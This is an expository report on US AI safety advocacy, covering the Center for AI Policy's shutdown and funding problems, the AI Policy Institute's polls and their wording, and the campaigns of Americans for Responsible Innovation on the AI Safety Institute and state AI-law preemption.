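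In February 2025, CAIP brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill for a "demo day", where students showed staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. The student network grew to 25 colleges, and CAIP planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but it closed before then.

These figures measure CAIP's activity. The best evidence that it had an effect is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits strengthened a safety office's powers, protected its officials' financial independence and gave new powers to an agency able to use them. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

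Other results are harder to credit to CAIP. It endorsed two candidates for Congress who had promised to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments, in language that partly echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, and CAIP submitted fifteen. In the group's last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus lists eight bills that CAIP had endorsed but Congress had not passed.

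Green-Lowe knew that a count of meetings was weak evidence, because staffers are polite. He put more weight on repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, some of whom came to CAIP for advice. He also credited the group with better press coverage. Journalists had first treated AI safety groups as a billionaires' project but were now discussing their proposals. A reviewer of Williams's essay suggested a different reason for the change, that reporters had first thought effective altruists dominated AI policy and turned their attention to the industry when they saw it had more influence. Williams found this explanation fairly convincing.

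Williams says "we don't really know" whether the work had any impact. CAIP had designed itself to be useful in a crisis, but no crisis occurred before it closed.

### The money runs out

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after half an hour on Zoom. Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find and recruit an employee and about one hour to raise that person's salary for a year. He hired as fast as he found suitable people. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half.

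CAIP's ten-person team cost at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month. About 93% of that went on salaries and health insurance, roughly $150,000 per person. The rest went on events (about 3%), office space (2%) and other administration (2%). In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 in reserve, enough for little more than a month.

Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had all turned it down, as had two individuals, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. Five possible sources were left:

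- the Future of Life Institute, which would not announce its grants until June
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a programme financed largely by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, which would probably pay in September or October
- the Siegel Foundation, which had not yet agreed to accept an application
- a private donor to a planned sister charity, held up by delays at the tax authorities
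- a new appeal on Manifund for one project, on chemical and biological risks

Even if all five had paid generously, the money would barely have covered the year's costs, and most of it would have arrived after CAIP had laid off its staff.

Green-Lowe considered a smaller team but rejected it. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and with only one, it would have left some important offices unvisited. The lobbyists also needed other staff to support them, because congressional staffers asked whom CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its proposals. When CAIP had employed nobody to organize volunteers or talk to industry, it had lost credibility because it couldn't answer. Green-Lowe had tried offering lower salaries in 2024, but the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

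This explains why ten people worked better than six, but CAIP had published its first bill with a staff of about five. A group that size could not have covered all of Congress, but it might have kept the bill up to date and visited the few committees that mattered most. Insisting on the full team also made CAIP harder to fund, since a donor with $300,000 could not be sure the money would achieve anything lasting.

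CAIP made its public appeal very late. In comments on the appeal, Green-Lowe admitted that CAIP perhaps should have started writing much earlier for the forums that EA and AI safety donors read, and said it had turned to small donors only as a last resort. Some individuals gave, but not enough. In its last normal week, CAIP finished an estimate of what its bill would cost to implement, then stopped work.

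### Why did the funders leave?

None of the funders seems to have published its reasons. They told Green-Lowe that other groups looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed effective, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. He could not get specific criticisms from them. Nearly all the public evidence therefore comes from people who wanted the group to survive.

That makes Williams's account of CAIP's own mistakes more credible. He began his essay believing that funders opposed advocacy in general, but changed his mind after several people who knew the funding world told him the problem was mainly with CAIP. In *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, he reports that the mistake people mentioned most was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their jobs, and the group lacked technical expertise. Restructuring only partly helped. Its leaders also disagreed about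 strategy, and two founding members left early. In CAIP's defense, he notes that slower growth was not the obvious choice in 2024, when donors were eager, and that nobody he spoke to thought the group had done more harm than good.

Green-Lowe mostly blames how funders reacted to one departure. He thinks Larsen lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders without formal criteria for judging grants read far too much into it. But one departing member told Williams that they had come to doubt Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, were "not excited about our team", and found advocacy a poor personal fit. A funder could reasonably take the first two reasons for leaving as information about CAIP.

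Williams also argues that funders held advocacy groups to too high a standard. They expected star leaders and staff with long experience in AI safety or on Capitol Hill, because they feared that a clumsy group would make the issue partisan or exhaust the patience of offices that better advocates needed. By his rough estimate, less than 3% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. But SFF had supported CAIP more than once, and Open Philanthropy had given a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Other lobbying groups raised money in the same years without any public sign of trouble. High standards would explain why CAIP's faults led to its closure, but not why CAIP in particular failed to meet them.

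A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage had scared off funders, but did not know whether the articles had affected any decision. A wealthy donor might well have preferred a less outspoken group after reading the late-2023 articles on EA-linked money, such as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. But the timing fits this explanation poorly, because CAIP raised money most easily in 2024, soon after the worst of the coverage, and lost funding in 2025, when by Green-Lowe's own account the coverage had improved.

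Another commenter wondered whether funders with stakes in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that they did. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and helped fund CAIP.

### Has anyone taken its place?

When CAIP closed, Williams called for a "CAIP 2.0" and assembled a package of its internal documents for whoever might start one. He wrote that no remaining advocacy group was developing strong safety legislation and speaking frankly about catastrophic risk. No direct successor has appeared, but other organizations have taken up parts of CAIP's work. ControlAI talks about extinction as openly as CAIP did and asks for a ban on superintelligence, though CAIP had thought that making this request would end a meeting.

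Proposals for mandatory audits have advanced further in Congress since CAIP closed than they did while it operated. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office, the bill would require very large developers to retain a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government, which could issue an emergency order. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists five sponsors from both parties and shows the bill waiting in a House committee.

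This resembles CAIP's plan of private auditors backed by a federal office, though there is no public evidence that the sponsors drew on it. The bill also omits CAIP's most contested idea, requiring government approval before deployment. It grew out of a broader draft by the same two members. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft relied on disclosure and audits and did not require such approval either.

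Americans for Responsible Innovation now asks for binding rules too. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), published in August, would let the government go to court to halt a dangerous system. It would cover developers that spend $100 million a year on training, a tenth of the figure in CAIP's second bill. The framework also reports that the Trump administration was by then regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified. CAIP had wanted Congress to set those criteria in law in advance.

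## AI Policy Institute: opinion polls as advocacy

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded a financial services company, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023 to commission polls on AI, get them into the news quickly and show politicians that voters favor caution. AIPI tells congressional staff that voters already think advanced AI is dangerous, whereas the Center for AI Policy tried to persuade the staff themselves. Lawmakers who doubt the arguments about extinction may still hesitate to oppose most of the electorate.

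AIPI openly aimed to do more than measure opinion. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, it wrote that the field lacked a group to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and recommend legislation. It expected its polls to convince lawmakers that it was an expert on AI safety. It also conceded, as a weakness in the plan, that voters cared less about AI than about other issues.

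### The first poll

For its first poll, AIPI hired YouGov, an established polling company, to survey 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Voters preferred slowing AI development down to speeding it up by 72% to 8%, and 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. 70% agreed with an item that closely followed the extinction statement the Center for AI Safety had published in May. The announcement paraphrased most of the other questions and linked to a file with their wording.

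Some poll results were reported inconsistently or incompletely. AI Policy Institute gave the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as both 83% and 86%. It also said that voters supported a federal AI agency by more than three to one. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* printed the full result, 56% to 14%, with 30% unsure. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 82% wanted to slow AI down, but the poll's figure was 72%.

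AIPI held back some of the results for a second release, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* (2023), so one survey gave it two chances at coverage.

### How a poll becomes a headline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI developers to take part in voluntary reviews of their models. Eight days later the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) began asking voters whether such reviews should be voluntary or required. They favored required reviews by 65% to 22%, according to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the wording of all 35 questions.

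AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It found them through Cint Exchange, which supplies access to online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. AIPI weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote to make the sample better match the electorate. It also gave less weight to people who failed questions designed to catch careless respondents.

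Weighting corrects the mix of groups in a sample, but not the differences between young men who join survey panels and young men who don't. It also makes the results less precise. A simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, but AIPI reports 4.2 points, the margin for a random sample of about 540. Even this figure depends on treating the panel as a random sample.

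AIPI defends its method by citing a 2023 test in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), the report on the June poll, says the results matched closely. This is some reassurance about AIPI's vendor, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so both companies' polls could share the same errors.

NBC News and The Hill both covered the poll, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). The most widely reported result was 68% support for a formal government review of advanced models before release, which also led Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. For that question, AIPI first compared AI review to the review of new drugs, then asked people to choose between a formal review and relying mostly on companies, with the government stepping in "mainly after problems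 occur". When AIPI instead asked whether people supported a formal review, and gave an argument for each side, 65% said yes. Support for government testing for national security risks was 59%.

To get attention, AIPI also gave a June 2024 poll to TIME, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. It surveyed 1,222 adults in one day for its *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, and a poll that fast can reach reporters while they are still writing about the event that prompted it.

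AIPI tries to reach politicians by polling the places where they face close elections. In January and February 2026 it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both surveys, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. AIPI's release, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quoted a lobbyist from its sister organization calling for legislation "now". The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, took a more direct approach, polling the constituents of two House members whose draft bill would have blocked some state AI laws and naming both members in the headline of *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

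### How much depends on the question

In AIPI's June 2026 poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. AIPI described a temporary ban on building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", lasting until research had shown that such systems would be safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% the safety measures. Support for banning new data centers in the respondent's own community also fell, from 57% to 38%, when people could choose data centers with AI guardrails instead.

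Campaigners for a ban could accurately quote the 63% figure, and opponents the 21% figure. The AI Policy Institute published both and concluded that voters were objecting to a lack of rules more than they were asking for a ban, which is a fair reading.

Other parts of the report are less careful. AIPI says its central questions presented regulation along with the argument against it. But the question behind its best result, 78% for guardrails and 8% for no regulation, included no drawback of guardrails and no benefit of going without them, while the guardrails option included preventing bioweapons and loss of human control. A chart heading also claims that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. That is true of the eight measures in the chart, but in the same poll 61% of Republicans chose government-led safety standards over company-led ones, and 49% supported working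 with other countries on shared standards.

The highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements. The most popular was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", with 86% agreeing and 6% disagreeing. This format encourages acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Pollsters can measure the effect by giving half the sample the opposite statement and seeing whether many people agree with that too, but AIPI's questionnaire had no reversed statements. Another item, which 84% agreed with, combined two ideas, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it.

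The off-switch statement is also easy to agree with because respondents did not have to consider who would control the switch, what it would do to a business that relied on the system, or whether engineers know how to build one. The 86% is evidence that hardly anyone objects to the idea, but a legislator can learn little from it about support for a particular law.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

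Both sides used polls in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a poll in May. AIPI followed with several, and in August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted one by the firm Bold Decision.

| Fieldwork, 2024 | Source of the poll | Support | Oppose |
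|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | – |
| 9 July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August (release) | AIPI | 70% | – |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with wording agreed with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% |

In its July question, published in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then told them that supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents said the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hurt small and open-source developers. It also described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which probably weakened the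 opponents' case.

The Bold Decision question included no argument for the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the memo on the poll, shows that respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state regulator and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring "state bureaucrats". After a sentence about companies leaving the state, Bold Decision asked for their view "given everything you just read".

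The fines were the most misleading part, because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the Chamber's poll a push poll, meaning one designed to persuade respondents, and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill judged AIPI's question much fairer. By then Politico's California newsletter had reported the Chamber's result, before the Chamber published the full questions.

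Colson then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of AI regulation. Their question, printed in AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, mentioned the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. For the opponents' case, it focused on open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and safety research. Among 1,018 likely California voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

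That is a lead of 37 points, close to AIPI's 39 in July and 55 points away from the Chamber's result. AIPI's wording therefore does not seem to have inflated support for this bill much. The comparison is limited because AIPI also ran the joint poll, and because the agreed question reflected Ball's worries about concentrated power more than the Chamber's worries about jobs and companies leaving.

The lead also shrank as respondents heard more. When the pollsters gave further arguments for each side, 54% sided with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they named prominent people on each side, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. Voters in a real campaign would hear both the arguments and the names, so the smaller lead may better indicate how a public vote would have gone.

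The two camps got opposite answers about who should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked whether federal or state government was the better place for AI policy; 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. Colson and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive; 47% wanted the state to take the lead, and 34% still wanted only federal rules.

AIPI and its allies used the polls while the bill was moving through the legislature. The Future of Life Institute published the July results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). AIPI aimed its early August poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, at the AI company Anthropic, which wanted amendments. The legislature passed a version that addressed some of Anthropic's concerns. Newsom vetoed it, though Californians in AIPI's July poll had wanted him to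 sign the bill by 52% to 14%.

### Do voters care enough to vote on it?

The July 2024 survey gives one possible reason why Newsom could ignore those numbers. AI Policy Institute asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a state legislator who had supported SB 1047. 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to, and 16% said less likely. More people were also unsure whether their representatives should vote for the bill (38%) than whether they supported it themselves (22%).

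Concern has spread since then without making AI a leading election issue. In September 2026, a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who had lost a congressional race after the AI industry targeted him, polled 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last among 13 issues the voters said they cared about. The group had reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the result more credible.

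A survey can make AI look much more urgent by asking about it alone. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. Those voters didn't have to rank AI against prices or health care. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without planning to change their own vote.

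The polls can still help lobbyists despite the issue's low salience. A legislator deciding on an obscure bill may only want to know that voting for it is safe, and broad but shallow support is enough to show that. Such support protects the legislator much less when an industry threatens to spend heavily against them.

### What independent pollsters find

Organizations with no position on AI policy have found similar views. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found in October 2026 that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too fast,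 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.

More Americans also expect AI to do harm than good. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. AIPI similarly found in June that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18% were more excited.

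Independent polls also support AIPI's claim that the parties largely agree. In a survey from late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 65% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, much as AIPI's respondents preferred guardrails to a ban.

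The size of the majority was less certain when AIPI started. Its 2023 figure of 72% for slowing down was well above those of some other surveys that year, several of which the research group AI Impacts collected. In one by the polling company Public First (not the later election group of the same name), people could also choose to continue at about the same pace. In that survey, 33% wanted to slow down, 39% chose the same pace and 11% wanted to speed up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% thought development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. By 2026, independent polls were finding majorities of 63% to 71% who thought AI was moving too fast. AIPI's early figure no longer looks unusual, although thinking AI is moving too fast is a little different from wanting someone to slow it down.

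Fear of extinction is widespread too, though it may not be what worries people most. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, the university's computing specialist, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. AIPI's guardrails question mentions bioweapons and loss of control together, so its results don't distinguish voters who fear misuse from those who fear losing control of AI. This matters for policy because rules against misuse may do little about a system that escapes control.

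### The AI Policy Network

AIPI is a 501(c)(3) charity that works alongside a lobbying group, the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which it calls its "sister advocacy organization". AIPN is a 501(c)(4) and has hired the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol, according to congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, is AIPN's president of government affairs and runs its dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*.

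AIPN says it aims to build support for policies that prepare the United States for advanced AI. According to the legislative tracking service Legis1, it wants federal testing of advanced systems, safeguards to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and national security planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the first half of 2026 it lobbied on the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, the AI Guardrails Act and the monitoring of foreign AGI projects. By July it was also lobbying on the House and Senate versions of the annual defense bill. Like the CAIS Action Fund, it appeals to Congress largely on national security grounds, but it also warns lawmakers about "uncontrolled superintelligence".

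AIPI's polls measure public support for much of this agenda. In June 2026 it found 64% support for giving the government's AI testing office a permanent basis in law. A week after that survey, it polled 1,023 likely voters on three chip bills before Congress. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 60% supported the Chip Security Act, which the CAIS Action Fund also backs, and 15% opposed it. The release describes the bill as adding "security checks" to exported chips but doesn't mention the location tracking that critics object to.

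The two groups present the polling differently. When Beall commented on the battleground surveys for AIPN, he called them "our polling". AIPI described itself in 2023 as a think tank founded to advocate for oversight of AI, but by June 2026 it said it conducted "independent research and polling". The introduction to its June report doesn't mention AIPN. AIPI does publish its full questions, so a staffer who receives one of its charts can check what choices voters were given.

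## Americans for Responsible Innovation: a large Washington generalist

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded in Washington in late 2023, works on almost every AI issue that comes before Congress. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), by comparison, had two lobbyists and one main bill. In a 2025 survey of advocacy groups, the former CAIP researcher Tristan Williams wrote that ARI had built the biggest team in the field.

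Carson, a Democrat, had been a congressman and under secretary of the Army. He realized in the Army job that AI would transform warfare, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). ChatGPT then led him to conclude that Congress needed bipartisan advice on AI's civilian effects from people outside Silicon Valley. Gastfriend had run a digital health startup, and Axios described him as an effective altruist. The two founders provided the first funding themselves and brought Republicans and libertarians onto the board. ARI is a 501(c)(4) and refuses money from for-profit companies and from outside the United States, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*.

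When ARI launched publicly on 6 March 2024, its founders wanted to answer a common industry complaint that Washington doesn't know how to regulate AI. They proposed borrowing from industries it already regulates. A new board would oversee AI auditors, as an existing one oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Cloud providers would have to check who was renting their computers to train AI, as banks check their customers. Democracies would coordinate exports through an AI version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and companies would report failures to a shared database, a practice from cybersecurity. ARI also wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike CAIP's bill, none of these proposals required a company to get a permit before releasing a model.

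### Help on every AI question

*Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) divided the group's work into current harms such as biased algorithms, national security matters such as export controls, and "emerging risks" that could grow unpredictably as AI improves. Williams describes the group's strategy as becoming the "one stop shop" for AI policy in Washington. He notes that this includes work on catastrophic risks that other groups mostly neglect, such as using AI to make biological weapons.

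ARI seems to be betting that congressional staff who get useful help from it on everyday issues will come to trust it on catastrophic risks. A staffer may see no reason to meet a specialist in human extinction, but may well need help this month with a bill on chatbots and children. If ARI's help is good, the staffer is more likely to take its call about biological weapons. The subjects ARI covered in 2026 fit this approach. Its *Research* page lists reports on data centers, chatbot safety for minors and human control of autonomous weapons. In August it added a report on treating AI as critical infrastructure and a blueprint for governing frontier AI.

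ARI does several jobs in-house that smaller groups have to share out or skip. Its policy staff write reports and proposals, and its government affairs staff, who include former aides to senators of both parties, take them to congressional offices. A coalitions director recruits other organizations, and the communications team handles reporters and online campaigns, according to ARI's *Team* page. When congressional staffers ask what other groups think of a proposal, a question that had embarrassed CAIP, ARI can often show them a letter those groups have signed.

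### The campaign for the AI Safety Institute

ARI's first big campaign was for a law to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. The institute, a small office inside NIST, tested advanced models and worked on voluntary standards. President Biden had created it through an executive order that Donald Trump was promising to repeal.

ARI's partner was the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. On 29 July 2024, days before the Senate Commerce Committee considered a bill to authorize the institute, the two groups sent committee leaders a letter with more than 45 signatories. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. MeriTalk reported that the committee approved the bill over the objections of its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, who called the institute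 "radical".

On 21 October the two groups wrote again, this time to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. More than 60 organizations signed, including CAIP, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and the AI Policy Institute. Anthropic, Google, Intel and Lockheed Martin were new signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which had signed in July, did not sign this letter.

In the October letter, the Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked Congress to reconcile the Senate bill with a similar House bill and to fund research and pre-release model testing. They cited American leadership and national security, but not catastrophic risk, and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules. Carson called the legislation the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's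 *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

Companies risked little by signing because the standards would be voluntary, and a respected federal body might make customers more willing to buy AI. Safety groups instead wanted the bill to create a permanent team of government experts that could take on stronger powers later.

After the November election, supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense act. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-sponsored the House version, was "highly confident" that at least part of it would pass, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Bill Foster, a Democrat, was less hopeful because the bills had no dedicated funding. In December, congressional leaders failed to agree on an AI package for the defense act, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for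 tech* (2024).

Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) blames a few Republican senators, including Cruz, who saw the bill as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. ARI and ITI had won over most of the industry and much of the safety field, but they couldn't change the institute's origin under Biden. Leaders rarely add a measure to a must-pass bill over determined objections, so the opposition of those few senators outweighed the support of 60 organizations.

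The institute survived without the law, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Carson welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. The administration's announcement named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as priorities but, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* pointed out, left out loss of control.

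A year later, on 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would put the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, up from at most $10 million that Congress had provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought $100 million was more realistic but withdrew his amendment.

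### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. This was an extreme form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because Congress usually replaces the state rules with federal ones and this bill did not. Safety advocates had a lot to lose, because California's legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024 while Congress had passed nothing comparable.

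Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps unrelated measures out of such bills, so Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. But the change let opponents warn that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the entire $42 billion broadband program, not just of the $500 million in new money, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) explains.

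ARI worked mainly by organizing other people. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) sent Congress a letter against the ban. The two lead signers were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. The legislators argued that Congress had failed for years to act on privacy and social media, and that the ban would also stop states from responding to new problems such as AI scams aimed at older people. ARI publicized the letter but did not organize it alone. The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* also credits Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Coalition itself.

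ARI then worked with Accountable Tech and Public Citizen to gather more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks, according to MacKenzie in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. In the last week of June, it held a press conference where Republican state lawmakers spoke against the ban. It also helped assemble a coalition of more than 130 organizations, from the NAACP to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

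Other opponents had more direct influence on Republican senators. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress in May. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote, including Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide.

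The decision depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and the ban's loudest critic in her party. On the last weekend of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety laws and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. On Monday 30 June the coalition attacked the compromise in another letter. The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The coalition argued that a law written specifically for AI burdens AI by design, and that the ELVIS Act would therefore probably fail the test.

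Blackburn abandoned the deal that day and, with Democrat Maria Cantwell, introduced an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. the next day. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, she said the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that on Tuesday she also cited "problems with the language". The timing suggests the coalition's argument may have helped, but she had criticized the ban for weeks before the deal, and Nashville's music industry had its own reasons to defend the ELVIS Act.

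The ban was also less unpopular than the 99 votes suggest. Zvi quotes Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, who said Republican leaders arranged a unanimous vote to reunite the party once Blackburn's reversal had doomed the ban. Cruz thought his compromise would have passed easily if she had kept supporting it. ARI's most valuable contribution was probably its work with Republican state lawmakers, since the contest was close and the opposition that mattered came from Republicans.

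Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, through the annual defense bill. This time 280 state lawmakers signed a letter of opposition, which ARI published. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Republican leaders dropped the idea in December after members of their own party objected. ARI and its partners later petitioned the House Democrats' AI commission to oppose preemption as well, and pointed out that more than 3,000 signatures came from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*.

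### The cost of a broad coalition

Hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk during the 2025 fight. Zvi noted with some dismay that the opponents who swayed Republicans talked about children, copyright, privacy and the power of big technology companies. He thought this was acceptable for defeating a bad bill, because every objection helps, but argued that to pass a good one, advocates have to explain what they really want it to do. A reader concluded instead that safety advocates should build large coalitions around issues that other people care about.

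Williams complained that none of the groups left after CAIP spoke frankly about catastrophic risk. That complaint fits ARI especially well, though he also praised ARI's experience and research team.

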